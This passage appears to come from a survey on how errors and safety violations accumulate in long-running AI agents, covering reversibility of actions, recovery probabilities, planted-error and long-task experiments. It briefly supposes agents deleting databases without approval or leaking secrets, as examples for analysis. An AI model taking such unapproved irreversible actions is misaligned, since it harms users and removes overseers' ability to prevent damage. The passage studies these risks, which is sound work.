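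| Database deleted, with a backup | no deletion without approval | no data lost for good | yes, up to the last backup |
| Database deleted, no backup | no data lost for good | every loss gets a prompt report | no |
| Secret disclosed | no outsider learns the secret | every leak gets a prompt report | no |

The email is the most debatable row. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by their effect on the world. Some change nothing, such as reading a file, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. A "compensable" action has no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. For an irreversible action, even that is impossible at a reasonable cost. They count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders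 in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the user can still get an acceptable outcome, while Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the previous state can be restored. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it does nothing if the email sent a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, although the agent used the same tool in the same way.

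Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A nightly backup that only an administrator can restore meets the first condition but not the second. A leaked secret fails the third, however good the backups are.

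### Two senses of "irreversible"

An event can be irreversible because the record of the run already contains a rule violation, or because the world can't be returned to its earlier state. An agent that deletes a database without approval and then restores every row from a backup has done something irreversible only in the first sense. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an agent whose task is to make an omelette. The agent has to break eggs, which can't be put back together, but it breaks no rule, so its action is irreversible only in the second sense.

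The second sense has its own literature. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a number. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting back that any policy could achieve. With γ = 0.99, a certain return that takes 100 steps scores 0.37, so the measure also reflects how slow the way back is.

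This number describes the best possible policy, whereas the recovery probability b describes what a particular agent does. *Learning to Undo* (2025) measures something closer to b. For each action a learning agent takes, its method records whether the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps, and estimates the probability of return from these records. A low estimate may mean that return is impossible, or only that this agent rarely goes back.

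Irreversible states in the second sense are absorbing, like the lost state in the three-state chain. An agent that enters one can only stay there or move to another irreversible state, because if it could reach a state with a way back, the first state would have had a way back too. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses this property to penalise a learning agent, which keeps receiving the lowest reward once it enters an irreversible state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) builds such a trap into a navigation task, as a region that pulls the agent in with more force than the agent can exert. Enlarging the trap does not make the goal harder to reach for an agent that stays on the best path, so the benchmark can vary the severity of mistakes separately from the difficulty of the task.

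The two senses still differ, because whether the world can be restored depends on the means available, and those can improve. Someone may find a copy of the deleted database on an old laptop, but the agent still deleted the database without approval.

It is also unclear which earlier state the agent should restore. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the agent is penalized for distance from the starting state, it has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the starting state becomes unreachable once the customer eats the dish. They prefer to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. Ordinary backups raise the same issue. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file brings back the original contents but erases whatever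 a colleague has written since. Measured against the starting state, the undo is perfect even though the colleague's work is lost.

### Mistakes before a point of commitment

Self-correction can prevent a violation if it happens early enough. Suppose an agent makes a mistake m steps before a point of commitment, and has probability b of repairing it at each step in between. The mistake has to escape repair m times, so it is still there at the commitment with probability

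(1 − b)^m.

The middle column of the table uses b = 0.3. The last column is for an agent that never notices a fifth of its mistakes and repairs the others at the same rate, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.7^m.

| Steps before commitment | Mistake survives | With 20% blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 20% |

The formula assumes that the agent has a fresh chance of noticing a mistake at every step, and the last column shows how much the results depend on this assumption. After ten steps, nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones the agent can't see, so another ten steps of the same kind of checking would hardly help, though a different checker might.

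The formula also tracks only one mistake, while a working agent keeps making new ones. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.3, the two-state agent is mistaken 9% of the time however long it works, so it has a 9% chance of being in a mistaken state when it commits. If it spends the last ten steps only reviewing, without introducing new errors, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If it introduces errors during the review at the same rate as before, the chance stays at 9%. A review period is therefore useful to the extent that the agent makes fewer new errors while reviewing than while working.

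Review can't catch a mistake made in the committing step itself, which is the row m = 0. Suppose an agent sends 100 separate emails. One draft in ten contains a mistake, the agent reviews each draft for ten steps at b = 0.3 with no blind spots, and one time in a thousand it picks the wrong recipient as it presses send. Each email then has about a 0.38% chance of going wrong, and the chance that all 100 are fine is 68%. Without review, that chance would be about 0.002%. With endless review it would be 90%, and only a lower rate of wrong recipients could raise it further.

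The value of b may also be lower before a commitment than after it, because the most informative feedback is often a consequence of the commitment. A programmer can see tests fail before the program ships, but someone who sends an email may learn of a mistake only when the reply asks, "why are you telling me this?"

Engineers who build crash-recovery systems have long distinguished between what can be rolled back and what cannot. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. Before a system sends output to them, it has to make sure that it will never need to roll back the state that produced the output. It can do this by saving enough information first, since a crash only destroys information. An agent's mistake is harder to guard against this way because the agent's state is intact but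 wrong, and a saved copy will be wrong too.

### From correctness to safety

LeCun's argument that long outputs must be wrong assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. This assumption is questionable for text, but it holds by definition for a safety property, because nothing an agent does after a violation can undo it. So the chance that a run contains no violation is the product of one minus the hazard rate at each step. Recovery is therefore a good reply to the claim about long outputs, but not to the claim that long-running agents must eventually violate a safety requirement. Only prevention helps with the second claim, and that includes catching a mistake before its point of commitment.

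The definition alone doesn't show that a violation is certain in the long run, though. One also has to show that the hazards don't shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. At many steps the hazard is zero because the agent has no means of doing the forbidden thing, as when an agent without email access can't send a wrong email.

"Correct on delivery" is a safety property, but the chance of meeting it need not fall with length, because the agent can break it at only one step. The important number is how many such steps, or points of commitment, a run contains. A 10,000-token report delivered once has one point of commitment, while an agent that sends 100 emails has 100. If the requirement is never to disclose a secret, every message that an outsider can read is a point of commitment. The length of a run is a poor guide to this number, since an agent may work for days on a private draft or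 post to a public channel in its first minute.

For the same reason, success rates are a poor guide to safety across many runs. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of a violation at each step, and a company runs it a thousand times a day for a thousand steps. Each run has a 99% chance of having no violations, but the company still has about ten violations a day. If 1% of runs gave wrong answers instead, the company could detect the failures and rerun those tasks. Rerunning the agent after a violation doesn't undo it, and creates a thousand new chances for another.

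### Requirements that come in degrees

One objection is that hardly anyone requires that a rule never be broken. Firms budget for mistakes, insure against them, refund customers and apologise. If a requirement can be partly met, recovering after a violation is still valuable.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a penalty based only on whether the baseline state is unreachable takes its highest value as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. In one of their test environments, a box blocks the agent's route, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or to the side, which leaves more options open. The agent can't exactly reverse either move, so the penalty is the same for both and gives it no reason to avoid the corner. They replace this penalty with relative reachability, the average loss in reachability over all states compared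 with the baseline. The formula □¬broken has the same defect as the original penalty. Once one vase is broken, further breakage makes no difference to the formula, so it can't be used to judge how well an agent limits the damage. A good account of safety has to reflect that stopping a leak after one record is much better than stopping it after a million.

Many requirements that can be met to different degrees have a part that can't be undone. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the theory from requirements that are met or broken to quantities that a run can score higher or lower on. One such quantity is the longest time that any request has to wait for its answer. Once one request has waited 50 seconds, nothing can bring the maximum back below 50. The average waiting time can come back down after a long enough series of quick answers, so no finite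 record determines it. A follow-up, *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023), connects the two settings through thresholds, each of which yields an ordinary yes-or-no requirement.

Harm is sometimes measured by an average, which can recover after a mistake, and sometimes by a quantity that can never fall, such as a maximum or a running total. Good work next month can bring a company's error rate back down after a bad month, but the number of people whose records have leaked can only go up. "At most 100 leaked records" is a looser version of "no leaked records", and both are safety properties.

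Spot, a software package for temporal logic, classifies 37 of the 55 formulas in a 1998 catalogue of common specification patterns as safety properties, whose violations cannot be repaired, and 12 as recurrence properties. This is some evidence against the idea that most requirements tolerate repair, but the catalogue does not weight patterns by how often engineers use them, and the classification does not measure how bad a violation would be.

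Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call. They put 333 in the lowest class, where read-only tools belong, and 115 of the remaining 203 in the most severe class. These draft labels were AI-assisted and based on the broadest effect each tool can have, so a tool that can post a harmless public comment is in the same class as one that can publish a password. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI-proposed ratings, the resulting labels matched the draft for 75 and were more severe for 67, so even the people who designed the scale have trouble applying it consistently. The labels still suggest that a large share of the actions that change anything are hard to undo. Most of those actions are probably harmless, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against using reversibility as a measure of severity.

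Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so the result is only as sound as their classification of actions. Since a better planner can't unsend an email, they recommend preventing these costs by changing the tools, for instance by putting irreversible steps last. Waghmare and Sufi add that even a compensable action may seriously harm people before the compensation arrives.

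The objection is therefore right about a large class of violations. A company with ten violations a day can treat them as a business expense if each one is a wrong charge that a $50 refund puts right. Expected harm is the number of violations times the average harm of each. Fast repair reduces the average harm but not the number of violations, which grows with the number of points of commitment. If each violation instead lets a stranger read someone's medical file, the patients would not have agreed in advance to any compensation, and only the number of violations is worth reducing.

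## Experiments that plant an error in a model's reasoning

How much repair helps depends on the recovery probability b and on the share of mistakes that a system never notices. Both are hard to measure by watching a model work, because a good model makes few errors on problems with known answers. Researchers therefore insert an error into a partial answer, let the model continue, and count how often the final answer is still right. They can give several models the same error to separate skill at repairing mistakes from skill at avoiding them.

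These experiments need prefilling, where a researcher writes the start of a model's reply and the model continues as if it had written that text itself. Many commercial models don't support prefilling, so most of the evidence comes from open models released in 2024 and 2025.

### Recovery within one answer

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven open models on mathematics. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, then planted a mistake, for instance by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model finished the solution without any hint that something was wrong, and LLaMA 3.1 405B compared the finished solution with a reference solution. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2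 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. LLaMA 3.3 70B then pointed out that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the overtime rate from $15 to $12.

The researchers ran the test once with openings each model had written itself, and once with a single set of openings from another model, so that all seven faced the same mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write long deliberations before answering.

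| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | Own opening | Shared opening | MATH-500, no planted error | Own opening | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
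| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

LeCun's formula assumes that models cannot recover from errors. If that were true, scores after a planted error would be close to zero. The three smallest models do score close to zero on GSM8K, but R1's score drops by only seven to nine points. Some of the planted changes may have been harmless, but no more than about a tenth of those on GSM8K, because Command R7B solves 88% of the unaltered problems and only 8.8% of those with shared openings.

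A model's ordinary accuracy poorly predicts how often it recovers from planted errors. LLaMA 3.3 70B and R1 both score 96.4% on GSM8K, but R1 recovers about twice as often. Command R7B scores only eight points below them without planted errors, but falls far behind when errors are planted.

On GSM8K, QwQ recovered in 66% of cases when it continued its own opening but in only 24% when it continued a shared opening. Silver and colleagues found that whether QwQ started checking its work depended on the style of the text it was continuing. A recovery rate can therefore drop because the text is unfamiliar to the model, even if the model knows the mathematics.

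Relative to their normal accuracy, all seven models recovered better on the harder MATH-500 problems than on GSM8K. LLaMA 3.3 70B kept 70% of its accuracy on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K. This is possibly because 100 tokens cover less of a long competition solution than of a short word problem, leaving more room to repair the error. More of the changes on MATH-500 may also have been harmless.

### The same error under another name

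A model can fail to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by showing a model the same error in two places. In one condition the error is in the model's own unfinished reply. In the other, the same words are in the user's message. A model that fixes the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently knows enough to fix it. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

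1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer for 65.2% of word problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply, a blind spot of 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The table shows average accuracy on three test sets. The last column shows a third condition, in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

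| Errors | Number | Model's own reply | User's message | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 286 | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Planted in word problems | 1,313 | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Made by language models on harder problems | 448 | 20% | 62% | 50% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. The blind spot was smaller in two commercial models that allow prefilling, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

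The model may leave its own error uncorrected because it has finished its reply, rather than because it can't detect the error, as the term "blind spot" suggests. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply, and the obvious thing to write is a solution. When its own reply already ends with "The answer is 3", the most likely next step is to stop, as the model does in Tsui's illustration. Adding "Wait" makes stopping there unlikely. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

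He also studied the internal activations of two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He averaged the difference between the activations in the two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed its own error. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. At a higher strength, accuracy reached 31.4%, still less than half the accuracy for user errors. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

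Adding "Wait" is also less useful as a remedy than the 89.3% suggests. Tsui added it only to replies he knew were wrong, but someone who doesn't know which replies are wrong would have to add it to the correct ones too. His experiment doesn't measure how many correct replies the model would then make wrong.

### A theory that does not explain it

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to prove why the blind spot exists. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's hidden state, the numbers that carry information from one step to the next. The matrix J_t describes how a small change in the state before step t alters the state after it. The product F of these matrices over all T steps describes how an early disturbance changes over the whole sequence. Its spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value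 of its eigenvalues, indicates whether disturbances grow when F acts repeatedly. Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1.

The proof treats an error in the user's message as fixed input and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance to the hidden state. This difference didn't exist in the experiment, because Tsui planted both errors as fixed text, which the model read in the same way apart from the markers that show whose turn it is. The proof also assumes, without justification, that a growing disturbance is impossible to notice. One could as easily argue that a bigger disturbance is easier to notice.

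In their second theorem, Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a word like "Wait" triggers correction if and only if its effect on the hidden state, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But they derive the opposite condition in the proof, that κ must be smaller than this. The threshold is also positive only when ρ is below 1, and by their first theorem, a model with ρ below 1 has no blind spot for the word to remove. This includes the model with ρ = 0.95 that they use to match Tsui's result for "Wait".

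Petrova and Vejsiu's experiments don't resolve the problems with the theory. They report a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention and 6.9% with "Wait" across four models, but these are Tsui's averages for 14 models (cutting 64.5% by 89.3% leaves 6.9%). The blind spots they list for their own four text models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. They also report that ρ is above 1 in the two models trained without reinforcement learning and below 1 in the two trained with it. That result might be worth reproducing independently, but for now there is no satisfactory theory of the blind spot.

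### Do stronger models repair less?

A study of models' natural errors appears to contradict the results of Silver and colleagues. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, collected their wrong solutions, and asked each model to detect its own errors, locate the first wrong step, and correct the answer.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
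|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected when asked to check | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own guess at the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors when asked to check, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". The first reason to doubt this finding is that the difference may be due to chance. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, and correcting 8 would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence intervals are 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, so the data are compatible with no difference.

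Even a real difference wouldn't show that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, because the models weren't correcting the same errors. Suppose DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 each fix 30% of easy errors and 5% of hard ones. If 15 of DeepSeek's 30 errors are hard, it corrects 17.5% overall. If GPT-3.5 makes 15 hard errors and 153 easy ones, it corrects 27.8%. These invented figures nearly reproduce Li's results with no difference in skill, because a larger share of DeepSeek's errors are hard.

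Li's own explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is much the same: strong models make fewer errors, but deeper ones. He reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, against 22% of DeepSeek's, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. The models classified their own errors, though, and a model that has misread a problem may not be the best judge of how it went wrong. (Petrova and Vejsiu take "depth" to mean an error's position in the text, and say that their theory matches Li's curve of correction against position. Li measured no such curve.)

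The shared openings of Silver and colleagues test the two readings more directly, because every model faces the same errors. Models with higher normal accuracy recover far more often, from 9% for the weakest models on GSM8K to 87% for R1, and the pattern on MATH-500 is similar. This favours the view that the strong model's remaining errors are harder, rather than that strong models are worse at repair. In any case, DeepSeek was still far ahead after correction, with 25 wrong answers out of 500 against 123 for GPT-3.5, not counting any right answers that a check may have changed to wrong ones.

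The other two parts of Li's study are harder to interpret. A model that labeled every solution wrong would score 100% on detection, and Li reports no false-alarm rate. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong, and Haiku's 10.1% a tendency to label them right. Haiku still corrected 29% of its errors, probably by solving the problems again without ever identifying its first attempts as wrong. The three-round figures have a similar weakness because Li started only from wrong solutions, so a new attempt could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Li also writes that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

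### What training adds

The results for reasoning models suggest that training matters more for correcting errors than for ordinary accuracy. In *Physics of Language Models*, an early controlled test, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The solutions compute one quantity after another, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before its inputs are known. Some models saw only correct solutions, while others saw solutions that frequently contained this mistake, each time followed immediately by a marker that cancels the step and then by the correct step.

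Both groups of models trained on the same number of tokens, using problems that needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23 operations, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and 94% after training on the solutions with the most mistakes and corrections. Models trained on data with a 20% mistake rate still made few mistakes themselves, cancelling fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

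Noticing an error was much easier than fixing it. Ye and colleagues added a small classifier that read the internal state of a model trained on error-free data and judged whether the next quantity could already be computed. It was right 99% of the time. When it flagged an error, they deleted the sentence and let the model try again. On one variant of the test, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while training on corrections raised it to 95%. One reason is that the 99% is an average over all quantities, and the classifier caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes.

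Ye and colleagues also found that LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters, could not teach correction to a model with error-free training. Full fine-tuning could, but it needed about as much data as the original training. Yet Tsui reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76% with LoRA and only 5,306 examples. This is probably because Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction, while Llama had been trained on a large part of the internet and could already fix the errors when they were the user's. Llama needed to learn when to use the skill, and examples almost entirely from outside mathematics were enough to improve it on mathematics. Part of the 76% is an artefact of measuring the blind spot as a ratio, since accuracy on the user's errors fell in two of the three test sets. But on word problems, accuracy on the model's own errors still rose from 2% to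 36%.

Tsui attributes models' lack of a self-correction habit to their training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. In the ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, because people who write example answers delete their mistakes. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words.

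Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from errors, which polished examples leave out. It rewards the right final answer, so an attempt that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as one that never went wrong. As in DAgger, the model learns from its own mistakes, but it receives a grade at the end instead of the right next step from an expert. Kumar and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded only verifiable results, and checking and backtracking appeared as a by-product. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's output got 92% of the word problems right after an error of its own and 89% after a user's error. The original Llama got 28% right after an error of its own.

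Tsui concludes that such training amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have, as do Silver and colleagues. Tsui's best evidence is that adding only the word "Wait" after every error raised DeepSeek-V3 from 57% to 90% on his tests, about the same as R1's 91%. The comparison favors "Wait", though, because R1 had to start reconsidering without a prompt.

### Checking answers that may be right

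Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which answers need correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and revise it, without any outside feedback on whether it was right. Revising often lowered accuracy. In a critical survey, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) concluded that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, but that earlier studies had not shown general success with the model's own feedback alone.

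These results are compatible with the planted-error experiments, which count repairs but give a model no right answers to spoil. Let p be the accuracy before a check, r the share of wrong answers that the check fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r,

which is higher than p only if p is below r/(r + s). That threshold is the long-run level of the two-state chain, with s as the error probability and r as the recovery probability. A check that fixes many errors can therefore still hurt a model that is usually right.

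Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured both r and s for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference. The table uses their figures for Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model checks its own draft. The last two columns follow from the formula, assuming the rates apply to Claude's own answers.

| Question set | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Check helps below | Accuracy after |
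|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (the hardest set) | 31.6% | 8.1% | 32.3% | 80% | 51.1% |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.3% | 82% | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 88.5% |

On HotpotQA the check fixes more than half of the errors but produces almost no overall gain, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one. The gain on GPQA is large, but part of it may have come from better prompting, since models averaged only 18.6% there with the basic prompt, less than guessing would score on the usual version with four options.

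Across all the models in Tie and colleagues' benchmark, results varied widely by method. Reflexion, which has a model reflect on its earlier attempts, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points when it relied on the model alone and raised it by 3.4 points when it could use external tools. Reasoning models gained little from additional correction. The researchers suggest that these models already correct themselves while answering. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that a model with high accuracy has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose.

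### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors show that recovery happens and allow fair comparisons between models and between kinds of training. They don't measure b for a model's natural mistakes, and b is probably lower for these.

A planted error is usually one that the model wouldn't have made, so it conflicts with what the model knows. A natural error comes from what the model believes, or from a misreading that it may well repeat when it checks. In the most direct evidence for this difference, Tsui showed three small models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's. In most of these tests the models fixed between 4% and 11%. Llama 3.1 8B fixed about 10% in one collection of mathematical errors, against 65% of the errors planted in word problems. The problems were different, and selecting errors that a model failed to correct the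 first time favours errors that are hard to correct. But those are the errors that remain in finished answers, and the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Tsui describes his 64.5% figure as a property of his design, not an estimate of how often models miss their errors in use.

Planted errors can also make a model look worse at recovering from errors than it is. QwQ recovered less often from inserted text in an unfamiliar style, and the models in Tsui's main test had to continue after an answer that already looked complete. A model that writes its own solution from start to finish may catch an error that it would miss in inserted text.

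The recovery rate for a whole answer also differs from b, which is the chance of repair at each step. LLaMA 3.3 70B got 43% of the word problems right after an error in its own opening. That could mean it had a 5.5% chance of repair at each of ten later steps, or that it fixed 43% of the errors immediately and the rest never. A longer answer would bring more repairs only in the first case, so researchers could tell the two apart by varying how much of the solution remains after the planted error. An agent's run differs further because it lasts many turns and its environment may return error messages.

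Silver and colleagues suggest making the planted errors more like natural mistakes. A researcher could choose a wrong continuation to which the tested model itself gives a high probability, instead of asking another model to invent an error. They couldn't do this because the services through which they ran the models didn't show the probabilities of individual tokens. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can see these probabilities.

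## Experiments that make the same task longer

Experiments with planted errors measure repair within one answer. To see how failures add up over a long run, researchers need to change the length of a task and as little else as possible. A job that takes a programmer eight hours usually has both more steps and harder steps than a ten-minute job, and either difference could explain why a model does worse on it. Repeating one simple step avoids this problem, because a model that can do the step once has all the knowledge it needs to do it a thousand times.

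If step difficulty stays fixed and success decays geometrically, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as the task gets longer. A line that flattens means the hazard rate is falling, while one that bends downwards means it is rising and long runs succeed less often than LeCun's formula predicts.

The amount of text the model has to read is hard to hold fixed when a task is made longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number of tokens a model can take in at once. The number of steps and the amount of text usually grow together, because each step leaves a record in the model's input.

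### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with only the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 68. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of leveling off, even though no single step required a large model.

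Sinha and colleagues scored the runs in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so a single mistake counts against only one turn. Turn accuracy also fell, which means the models made mistakes more often as the run went on, rather than at a steady rate.

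The models had trouble keeping a running total. Over long runs, they were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when they received the numbers directly and had to keep the total, and it declined fastest when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The error rate might be rising because models get worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains, or because reading their earlier mistakes makes them more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing the model's earlier replies with their own and controlling the share of wrong totals in them.

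Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of wrong totals rose.

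They tentatively suggest that a language model continues its input in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. On this account, the model errs because it follows the pattern in the text, not because its own output has led it into unfamiliar text, as Razied worried.

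Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3 32B fails within 15 turns, though. The history is correct until the first mistake, so the timing of that mistake depends only on the step and the length of the input. Self-conditioning starts after that, so it affects only tasks in which an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. Its effect on those tasks is large, because the error probability a in the two-state chain rises with every error.

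Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than the likely continuation. Another explanation may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Gemma 3 models had their earlier reasoning in the input and the Qwen3 models did not.

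Thinking also let models do far more in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, no model got beyond about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models all date from 2025, and the range among them suggests that such figures go out of date quickly.

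Task accuracy counts a run as a failure even if the model corrects its mistake, which Sinha and colleagues list as a limitation. Turn accuracy, taken literally, would penalize the correction itself, because a model that returned to the true total would have changed its previous total by the wrong amount. This probably matters little for the models that had to reply with a bare number, since they had no space to add everything up again. But the experiment measures how often models make mistakes and provides almost no evidence of how often they could have recovered.

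Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs to see whether self-conditioning happens outside controlled experiments. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). In one of the shopping runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because it is often unclear whether a step in a run was a mistake.

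### Shorter histories, self-checks and votes

If a record of past mistakes does harm, removing it should help. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it kept going. This works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a test on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Agents passed fewer tasks when they could keep less context, although they could query the apps again for anything they had lost. The decline was much steeper on tasks that took more steps, even when the software replaced the old context with a summary.

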